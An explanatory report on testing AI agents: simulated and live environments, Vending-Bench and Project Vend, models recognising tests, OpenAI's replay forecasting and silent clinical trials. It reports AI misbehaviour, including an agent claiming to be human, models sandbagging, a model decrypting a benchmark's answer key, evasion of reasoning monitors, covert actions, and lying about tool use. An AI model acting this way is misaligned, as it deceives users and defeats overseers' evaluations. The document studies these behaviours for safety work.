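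GPT-5.2 accounts for much of the difference. On live services it ranked first after the first turn but seventh overall, because it tended to give up early on long tasks and to invent tools that didn't exist. On imitated services it ranked third. Gemini 3 Pro rose from fifth after the first turn to first overall on live services, but ranked fourth on imitated ones. Results on imitated services were thus a better predictor of how well models start a task than of how well they finish it.

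The imitation put 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order by overall score. The mean maximum rank violation was 0.85 points, which is large given that the best and worst models were only 2.80 points apart on live services. With only nine models, a correlation of 0.60 could be due to chance.

The imitated services also seem to have been easier. All nine models scored higher for completing the task on them, averaging 6.6 compared with 3.5 on live services. These scores are comparable only if Xi and colleagues used the same ten-point scale and introduced the same faults in both modes. If they did, an airline relying on the imitation could misjudge both how the models rank and how well they perform.

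### A simulated vending machine

Running a business for a long time is a harder test than a single task, because a mistake on one day can cause trouble weeks later. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), who founded the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, simulated one of the simplest businesses they could think of. They gave each agent $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots, and charged it $2 a day.

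The agent can search the web, read and write emails, and check its stock and bank balance. It can't fill the machine itself, so it gives instructions to a second AI agent that stands in for a human worker. To buy stock, it finds a wholesaler online and emails it. The next day GPT-4o replies as the wholesaler, using facts about the real company from a web search, and the goods arrive a few days later. Each action moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours.

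A formula simulates the customers' purchases. For every product, GPT-4o sets a normal price, a normal number of daily sales and an elasticity, which determines how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of −2, for example, charging 25% more than the normal price would roughly halve sales. The program then adjusts the result for the weather, the day of the week, the month and the variety on offer, and adds random variation.

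A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the daily charge for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which includes cash and unsold stock at the wholesale price. Nine models had five runs each, and most runs took five to ten hours of real time.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218, followed by o3-mini with $907. One person who took the agent's role for five hours reached $844. The comparison with the human is weak because there was only one human run, and it stopped after 67 simulated days while the person was still selling. Claude kept selling for an average of 102 days, so part of its advantage came from having more time to trade.

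Claude's results also varied widely around its average. In its best run, it kept track of sales and worked out that it sold more at weekends. In its shortest run, it sold nothing. It believed a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business. When the $2 charges continued, it tried to report them to the FBI. All the models had some runs that went wrong, and Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when the model's memory filled up.

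### The same business in an office

Andon Labs then ran a real shop with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small fridge and some baskets in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Employees paid with real money and could message the agent, which they knew as Claudius.

| | Vending-Bench | First phase of Project Vend |
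|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the best of nine) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Customers | A formula | Anthropic employees |
| Wholesalers | GPT-4o, using facts about real companies | Andon Labs |
| Worker who fills the machine | A second AI agent | Andon Labs staff |
| Money | Imaginary | Real |
| Time | Months, compressed into hours | About a month |
| Number of runs | Five | One |
| Result | Average net worth rose from $500 to $2,218 | The shop lost money |

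Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch chocolate milk, and refused orders for harmful goods. But when an employee offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them, told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist, and gave discount codes to anyone who argued for one. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discounts, but resumed them within days.

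The simulation couldn't have exposed this weakness, because its customers were simulated by a formula and couldn't ask for discounts. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Lukas Petersson gives this as the main reason for the difference in performance. His explanation fits the details of the failures, but the comparison can't prove it, because the model, the tools and the range of products also differed, and the single run of the shop could have been unlucky.

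Another kind of failure in the real shop did appear first in simulation. At the end of March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, then claimed to be a person and promised to deliver products in a blue blazer. When staff questioned this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. In the simulated business, Claude had similarly tried to involve the FBI. In both cases, an agent that had been running for a long time formed a false belief about its situation, elaborated on it and appealed to an authority for help. A tester who had read the simulated runs would have had good reason to watch for this in the shop.

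### How real was the real shop?

Parts of the real shop were imitations too. Andon Labs played the wholesaler, and Claudius's email tool couldn't send messages to the outside world. The customers were real, but they were people who build AI systems for a living, who are much more likely than ordinary shoppers to test how far they can push an AI shopkeeper. Petersson explains in Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview, that Andon Labs asked a company it already worked with for space because a machine in a public place would probably have been vandalized.

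By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of technology companies, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help. People tried to trick most of the machines several times a day. Andon Labs accepts that this may make the test less realistic, but thinks the free attempts to find weaknesses are worth it.

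Staff also softened the consequences of the agents' decisions, which reduced losses but made the test less realistic. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a promotion in which customers could buy $50 of store credit for $1. A customer ordered $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay the bill with the credit he had just bought. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After a customer questioned the finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the promotion's orders. A human reviewer also stopped the agent from sending MIT an email about licensing algorithms.

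The shop did better in its second phase, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that by the end it rarely had a losing week. The agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later on Sonnet 4.5. It had software to keep track of customers and could always see what it had paid for each item. It also had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes.

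Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the manager approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots.

Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same months, so the figures can't show how much each contributed. Customers' behavior had changed too. Anthropic notes that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which helped Claudius's profits. They had moved on to other tricks, such as persuading Claudius that an employee had won an election to head its business.

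Andon Labs has built some of these lessons into a new simulation. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, agents now run the business for a full simulated year and have to cope with delays and with suppliers who try to exploit them. Axel Backlund says in the podcast that older models broke down early, whereas current ones always last the year. Other groups have simulated larger businesses, including a supermarket and up to four online stores with a shared warehouse, according to *AutoVend* (2026).

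The company has also moved further into the real world. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the office experiment led to AI-run stores and cafes within a year. One is a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease and human employees. According to AI Engineer (2026), the company made this move partly because models had begun to recognise simulations and might behave differently in them.

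### What copies well and what copies badly

Built environments reproduce interfaces and data formats best because these are already software. C-World keeps the original command format of every tool, so an agent that leaves out a required field makes the same mistake in either mode. Built environments also reproduce written rules well. Vending-Bench can charge exactly $2 a day, and the airline can program its copy to refuse any change that the fare rules forbid. If the assistant breaks such a rule in a good copy, it will probably break it in the real system.

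A test environment can reproduce messy data fairly well if the data comes from real records. A year-old extract from the airline's database would still contain misspelt names, duplicate bookings and notes in the wrong field, whereas a language model that invents passengers tends to produce tidy records. But an extract doesn't change while the assistant is working. In the real system, another employee might sell the last seat after the assistant sees it but before it tries to book it. The builder can add a program that sells seats at random, but it will only reproduce the patterns the builder knows about.

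Rare events raise the same difficulty. During Project Vend, an employee asked to fix a price in advance for a large quantity of onions to buy in January. Both agents were ready to agree until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The designers of a simulated shop would probably not have thought of that. Once builders know about an event, they can trigger it as often as they like, as C-World does with timeouts. This shows how an agent copes with the event, but not how often it will occur.

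Builders can simulate months in a few hours, but they can't easily reproduce everything that would have happened in that time. Vending-Bench does it by calculating each day's sales, and a long run does test whether an agent can keep track of its growing records. But the formula for customer behavior stays the same throughout. In the real shop, customers learned which arguments worked, shared them with each other and grew bored. Over a year, the airline would get a new timetable and new staff, and passengers would learn which phrases get them a free upgrade.

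Built environments reproduce hardly any of the real stakes. A simulation can subtract $49,000 from a balance without anyone losing money. This may make little difference to an agent that treats the balance as real, but it makes a large difference to the people around the agent, who will happily buy a $1 car in a game but might hesitate if a colleague had to pay for it. An employee supervising simulated bookings likewise has less reason to check each one.

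Simulators for cars and robots show the same division. Engineers can accurately copy the lanes, signs and traffic lights of a junction. It is harder to predict how a tyre grips wet leaves, how low sun affects a camera, or whether an oncoming driver will give way to a car that hesitates. For a robot arm, a rigid box is easier to simulate than a cable or a plastic bag, because the software has to calculate how soft material bends wherever something touches it. To measure the gap between simulation and reality, engineers repeat some of the simulated tasks physically, with the same robot, objects and starting positions. If the conditions differ, as they did in the vending machine pair, engineers can't tell how much of the gap comes from the simulator.

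The airline can therefore rely on a copied database to test whether its assistant uses the booking commands correctly and follows the fare rules. It should put much less trust in a simulated year. A good result there would show only that the assistant can handle the problems the simulation's builders thought of. A bad result would still be useful, because an assistant that loses track of its bookings under ordinary conditions is unlikely to do better with people who try to confuse it.

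### Working operators in a staged exercise

An organisation can make a simulated environment more realistic by bringing in the people who would use the system at work. In *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas*, Cashman, Milner and colleagues (2025) tried this with a prototype network sensor at Cyber Yankee, a two-week exercise in which National Guard units from New England defend critical infrastructure against a mock cyberattack.

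More than 300 people took part on a network of about 1,500 virtual machines, computers that exist only as software. Each of the four defending teams had 25 to 30 people and about 200 of these machines. Most were ordinary workstations where programs imitated office workers, so that the defenders had to find the attack among everyday traffic. The organisers left some weaknesses for an attacking team, made up mostly of Marine reservists, to exploit. In the military classification this is a virtual exercise, but it becomes partly live every third year, when the organisers connect the network to a real water treatment facility.

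The sensor records network traffic and compresses it into tables that AI software can analyse. It ran alongside the exercise, and the defenders didn't depend on it. It handled the workload easily, reducing about 20 megabytes of traffic an hour to about 6 kilobytes. But the network connections that copied traffic to it sometimes failed, so it received no data for part of the exercise. The organisers hadn't planned these failures, though similar ones happen in real networks. Testing the sensor on stored traffic records would not have revealed the problem.

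The operators suggested uses that the developers hadn't considered. The compressed tables are small enough to send over slow satellite links, where keeping such records had been impractical. One operator proposed applying the same analysis to the programs running on a single computer, and offered data to try it on.

Cashman and colleagues expect exercises like this to reduce errors in real operations, but theirs didn't measure that. They give no figures for how many attacks the sensor's data would have helped detect, and the exercise didn't compare teams with and without the sensor. Interest from people who have just seen a demonstration is weak evidence that they would use it. With four defending teams in the same exercise, the organisers could give the sensor to two of them and compare how quickly each team finds the same attack. Four teams would be too few for a firm conclusion, but repeating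 the comparison every year would gradually provide one.

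## Models that recognise a test, and replaying real conversations

A simulated booking system can copy the airline's commands exactly and still look artificial. For example, the passengers write tidy sentences, and every conversation contains a tempting chance to break a rule. Language models increasingly recognise such settings as tests. If a model then behaves differently, its score poorly predicts how it will treat real passengers. Developers try to measure how often this happens. OpenAI also tries to avoid it by having a new model continue real conversations that people had with an older one.

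### How recognition distorts a score

Suppose the airline wants to know how often its assistant makes a change that the fare rules forbid. The assistant does this in 2% of the conversations it takes for tests and in 10% of the others. It takes 70% of the test conversations for tests, and 10% of the real ones. Its failure rate is then 4.4% in the test (0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10%) and 9.2% in real use (0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 10%). In general,

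test rate − real rate = (*q*ₜ − *q*ᵤ) × (*f*₁ − *f*₀)

where *q*ₜ and *q*ᵤ are the shares of conversations the model takes for tests in testing and in use, *f*₁ is its failure rate when it suspects a test, and *f*₀ is its failure rate when it doesn't. The distortion disappears if the model is equally suspicious in both settings, or if suspicion doesn't change what it does. A developer therefore needs to know both how often a model recognises tests and what difference this makes. The formula also assumes that the two sets of conversations are otherwise alike, which is rarely quite true.

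*EvalDetectBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for measuring whether models recognise tests, points out that a model may behave well because it knows it is being tested, or badly because it has noticed that a simulation has no real consequences.

Ability scores can also be unreliable when a model recognises a test. Anthropic warns in its 2026 Risk Report that a model could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, when a test measures dangerous skills, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model can also score too high. The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web-search benchmark it was in, then found and decrypted the answer key. Because it had the key, its correct answer was no longer evidence that it could search.

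### Three ways to measure recognition

Researchers can check whether a model recognises a test by reading what it writes while it works, asking it, or looking for signals inside the network. These methods can give very different results for the same model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, used the first two methods on GPT-5.2, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The study also counted "metagaming", which is any reasoning by the model about how it is overseen or graded.

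| | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing unintended goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (fixing software bugs) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

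Reading the model's reasoning shows what it was considering as it worked, but misses anything it didn't write down. The 26.80% also combines tests with very different rates. About 6,000 of the 10,000 scheming samples came from one test about sabotage, in which the model's reasoning mentioned a test 44% of the time. In 8 of the 15 scheming tests, the monitor found no such statement. A low figure may become less reassuring as models change. In its report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledges that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, evaded monitors of its reasoning more successfully.

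Asking a model whether it was being tested is easy and needs no access to its reasoning. Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that models can often tell when they are being tested, and researchers still use their approach. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the answer doesn't reveal whether the model recognised the test during the task. A person asked "Was that a test?" may notice clues they had ignored until then. In the OpenAI study, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished transcript and judged it largely by obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its near-perfect scores show that the clues were there, but not that the model being tested acted on them.

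A model's internal activity could reveal that it recognises a test even if it never says so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports using a linear probe, a simple formula that turns this activity into a score, to distinguish test prompts from prompts in real use. In all six models tested, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. At 0.7, the probe would put three pairs in ten in the wrong order. It might also be detecting the formal style of test prompts rather than the model's recognition of a test. Outsiders usually can't use this method because they have no access to the network.

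Anthropic goes further by looking for signals connected to what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure from the report published with Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with tools for reading the network's internal state reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal signals connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures can't be compared with those for GPT-5.2, which come from different tests and a different definition. Anthropic's figures also depend on the judge correctly linking a signal to a choice.

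cheema objects that Anthropic reports hardly anything about the direction or size of the effect. If awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, readers still need to know whether the model would have behaved worse without it. In the formula above, Anthropic has published something close to *q*ₜ but not *f*₁ − *f*₀.

### What recognition changes

To estimate the effect, researchers have to change whether the model treats the task as a test while keeping the task the same. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did this by editing models' reasoning and counting covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Removing reasoning that the task might be a test increased covert actions, and adding it reduced them, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon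 may no longer ensure*. The same project had used training to cut covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in the model o3. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) acknowledges that part of this improvement may appear only during tests, because the training also made models mention tests more explicitly.

More recent evidence from OpenAI points the other way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings it meets during a task. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points depending on the model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0%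 to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

The models' guesses about what the test was measuring seem to explain much of this. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction will presumably ignore it, which would be the right response if the test were about resisting such instructions.

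Models that guess correctly might just be better at the task, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. The comparison between the test and real use is weaker evidence than this experiment, because the researchers could only approximately match test cases with real ones.

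*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a larger effect from a single sentence, in a small experiment with a newer Anthropic model. peralice gave Claude models a task with a built-in opportunity to cheat. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The line reveals that the task is a test and hints at what it measures, so the result fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding fairly well. It comes from one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

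Other researchers have found smaller or inconsistent effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Experiments that alter a model's internal activity to make it more or less suspicious have shifted behaviour by different amounts and in different directions, depending on the model. Testers therefore have to measure the effect for each model, and probably for each kind of test, rather than apply a standard correction to safety scores.

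A distorted test can still be useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, says that models that scored better in the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. The test's rates, however, were wrong by up to 37 points.

### The replay method, step by step

OpenAI's replay method, Deployment Simulation, gives a new model the kind of conversation it will have after release. Williams and colleagues describe the following procedure.

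1. Take a random sample of messages that people sent to the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Remove the old model's reply and everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any important ones to the list.
5. Have another model classify each reply using fixed instructions for every kind of misbehaviour, and calculate how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
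6. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. GPT-5 classified the replies into 20 categories, from hateful content to lying about tool use.

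The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The forecasts for the three earlier comparisons were retrospective. After seeing the GPT-5.4 results, the team also corrected two errors in the figures for the simpler methods it was comparing with replay. Both corrections made replay look less impressive. All three versions are public.

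### How accurate were the forecasts?

The study measures accuracy mainly by multiplicative error, which is the larger of the predicted and observed rates divided by the smaller. If a developer predicts 3 cases per 10,000 replies and observes 2, the error is 1.5. Predicting 2 and observing 3 gives the same error, and a perfect forecast scores 1. A ratio suits rare events because being wrong by 1 case per 10,000 hardly matters when the true rate is 100 per 10,000, but matters a lot when it is 2.

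OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. But most rates don't change much from one model to the next, so simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4 would also have given a median error of about 1.5, calculated from the published rates.

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Error of the forecast | Error of reusing the old rate |
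|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The forecast was closer than the old rate in 11 of the 20 categories, and the main statistical test found no overall advantage (*p* = 0.66). The forecast was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For example, the estimate for lying about tools tripled and was almost exactly right. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, but nobody can tell before release which categories will have them.

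Replay also did well at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's set of difficult prompts, which are real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). These 13 cases come from three releases and include only prohibited content, because the difficult prompts don't cover behaviour such as lying about tools. Across all 27 cases, including the smaller changes, replay was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

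Part of the difference comes from extremist content. The difficult prompts never produced any from any of the models, so they predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong three times. In the 10 cases outside this category, replay was right 9 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. Replay still has the advantage of sampling enough conversations to detect a problem that occurs about once in 100,000 replies.

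### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 had learned to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. When the researchers later replayed older conversations with GPT-5.1, their automated search found the behaviour, so the method would have revealed it before release. This is the study's best example of finding an unknown problem, though it was also the study's worst forecast. The researchers know of no other significant new kind of misbehaviour in the ChatGPT conversations from those releases. Calculator hacking was also fairly common, so finding it is little evidence of whether the search would find a rarer problem.

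The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, well below GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any remaining difference from real use had to come from how they ran the replay. Such differences caused most of the largest errors. The team had generated replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT users, a problem it says it has since fixed. Without such differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

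### Whether models notice a replay

GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for real ones. It mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning in 0.007% of replays and 0.018% of real conversations, and metagaming occurred in 0.076% and 0.12%, respectively. Real conversations sometimes look like tests, often because a user is trying out the model or wants help with schoolwork.

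In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. In a pre-release test, a new model continues a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier replies. The new model might detect that those replies differ from what it would have written, and this comparison can't rule that out. More capable models may also detect clues that GPT-5.2 missed.

### Public conversations

Outside testers usually can't get a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its organisers gave people free access to older OpenAI models in return for permission to publish their chats.

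Estimates of misbehaviour rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by an average factor of 2.44 when based on WildChat, compared with 1.75 when based on recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. They are useful for noticing that one model fabricates facts far more often than another, but too imprecise to distinguish models with similar rates.

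*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study with more models, found that WildChat works much less well for behaviour involving tools and long tasks. Errors for six such categories were about 37 times as large as for the others. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

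Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the model that classified the replies raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Accuracy fell much more for concealed uncertainty, because the classifier needs the reasoning to identify doubts that the reply leaves out.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial safety tests, and the WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. The rankings may be similar because both methods mostly detect common faults, such as invented facts, rather than the rare and serious ones Petri was designed to find. An OpenAI model judged the replies and may have favoured OpenAI's models. Using a different judge hardly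 changed the ranking, but that judge was also from OpenAI.

### Replaying an agent's work

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a conversation because the agent's next step depends on what its tools return. If the new model opens a file or runs a search that the old one didn't, the recorded session won't contain the result. Letting an unreleased model use live systems instead could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

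OpenAI has another language model write the missing tool results, as in the imitated services described earlier, but gives that model much more information. The model can consult the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past commands and results, and read-only versions of online services. It can also run some commands on the copied code and return the actual output.

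Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used its coding agent. They showed a model based on GPT-5.4 two endings to the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra information, it chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of it, this rose to 49.5%, no better than guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the real sessions. This suggests the simulated tools are realistic, but doesn't show how well the method predicts a new model's behaviour.

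A stronger model could still detect what GPT-5.4 missed. In its December statement, OpenAI warns that inconsistent tool results can reveal a replay as artificial even when the task came from real use. To keep the results consistent, the airline would need a copy of the schedule and seat map from the time of each original conversation, and would have to update it after every action.

### What a replay leaves out

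The user in a replay can't respond to the new model. OpenAI reports that simulating further turns didn't meaningfully improve its forecasts in early experiments. But OpenAI's categories concern single replies, such as one containing a false claim. The failures in the Oxford medical trial developed over whole conversations, so replaying a single reply would miss most of them.

Past conversations also contain only what people asked of the old system. If the airline lets its assistant issue refunds, last month's chats won't show how passengers try to get refunds they aren't owed. Even without a new feature, the way people use the assistant changes with the season and the news. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also adjusted its instructions during those weeks. They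 recommend replaying the most recent conversations available.

Replay is likely to miss rare harms. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has only about a 10% chance of including one. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The airline would have far fewer conversations. If it replayed 20,000 chats and found no failures, the rate could still be as high as 1.5 per 10,000, by the rule of three. Testers still need deliberate attacks and artificial scenarios to look for failures that would be serious even if they happened once.

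OpenAI also grades its own forecast. It chooses the categories, supplies the conversations, and uses its own model to classify replies before and after release. If that model fails to recognise a certain kind of lie, the rates before and after release will both be too low, and the forecast will still look accurate. Registering forecasts in advance makes it harder to choose favourable results later, but doesn't correct this error. An outside auditor could help by having people classify a random sample of the replies, including some that OpenAI's model classified as harmless. The auditor would need access to the private conversations.

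## Silent trials and supervised pilots

A replay test shows how an assistant would continue conversations that have already ended. To find out how the assistant handles today's cancellations, the airline has to run it on those cancellations, first in a silent trial, where nobody acts on its proposals, and then in a supervised pilot.

### How a silent trial works

Many silent trials take place in hospitals. Researchers also call them shadow trials or silent evaluations (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in context*). *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs such trials for AI models that read tissue slides. Three institutions have used it to test EAGLE, a model that predicts from a slide whether a tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene.

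1. The team freezes the system, so that all the results describe the same version.
2. Software searches the hospital's records at regular intervals for new cases that qualify.
3. The model processes each case once. The software gives every pairing of slide and model version its own code, so overlapping searches don't submit the same slide twice.
4. The software stores the answer, or a record of the failure if there is no answer, where the clinicians can't see it.
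5. The clinicians treat the patient as they normally would.
6. When the outcome becomes known, for example from a genetic test, the team links it to the stored answer and compares the two.

Recording the cases where the system fails to give an answer matters as much as recording its answers. If a model is correct on 95% of the slides it processes but never receives 10% of the eligible slides, it gives a correct answer for only about 86% of eligible slides.

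The last step is easiest when routine records already contain the outcome. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) reports a silent trial at GOSH, a London children's hospital, of a model that predicts on admission how long a heart patient will stay. The model ran on 1,052 admissions between January and June 2024. The hospital records when patients leave, so the researchers could check every prediction without asking an expert.

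Some trials are only partly silent. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes one at Singapore General Hospital, in which five nurses and five junior doctors prepared patients for surgery. They could consult the chatbot only after finalising their own decision, then recorded whether its answer matched the decision they had made with the senior physician. This design needs no link to the hospital's records and uses questions from real work. But the staff had just committed to an answer, which may have made them less willing to admit that a different one was better.

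### What live cases reveal

A model that does well on stored data can fail completely on new patients. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that checks images of infants' kidneys for a blockage that stops urine from draining. Its AUROC was 0.90 on stored data but 0.50, no better than guessing, in the silent trial. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the share of blockages on each side and the format of the images had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent cases. If the hospital had gone straight to a pilot, clinicians would have received the failed model's predictions.

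Stored data can also contain information that nobody has when the system must answer. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes software for running models inside medical record systems, notes that researchers sometimes exclude patients for reasons that become known only later. The airline would make the same mistake if it built its test set from passengers who eventually accepted a new flight. Nobody can know who will accept when a chat opens, and the test set would leave out the passengers who refuse every offer, who are probably the hardest to help.

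Tests on stored cases also miss timing problems. Campanella and colleagues note that a correct result can arrive too late to influence treatment. Similarly, a proposal that takes the rebooking assistant four minutes may be useless if the last seat sells in three.

Live cases still contain few of the rarest problems, so *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) tells teams to add difficult inputs at this stage, such as scans distorted by metal implants.

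Silent trials are spreading faster than agreement on how to run them. Campanella and colleagues cite a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review by Tikhomirov and colleagues found that researchers use different terms for silent trials, report them in different ways and have no formal guidance. A hospital told only that a product "passed a silent trial" therefore can't assume that anyone checked failed runs, late answers or results for different groups of patients.

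### Eighty disagreements in a thousand cases

Outcomes often don't show whether the system or the clinicians were right, so experts have to judge. Suppose the two disagree on 80 of 1,000 cases, and experts who don't know which answer came from which side agree with the system in 30 and with the clinicians in 50. If each case has one right answer, the system made 50 errors that the clinicians avoided and avoided 30 that they made. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

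The system is right 95% of the time only if it was right in all of the other 920 cases, where it and the clinicians gave the same answer. Some of those shared answers may be wrong. If the experts also review a random 100 of them and find 5 wrong, that implies about 46 shared errors among the 920.

| | Errors found in the disagreements | Estimated errors in all 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| System | 50 (5.0%) | 96 (9.6%) |
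| Clinicians | 30 (3.0%) | 76 (7.6%) |
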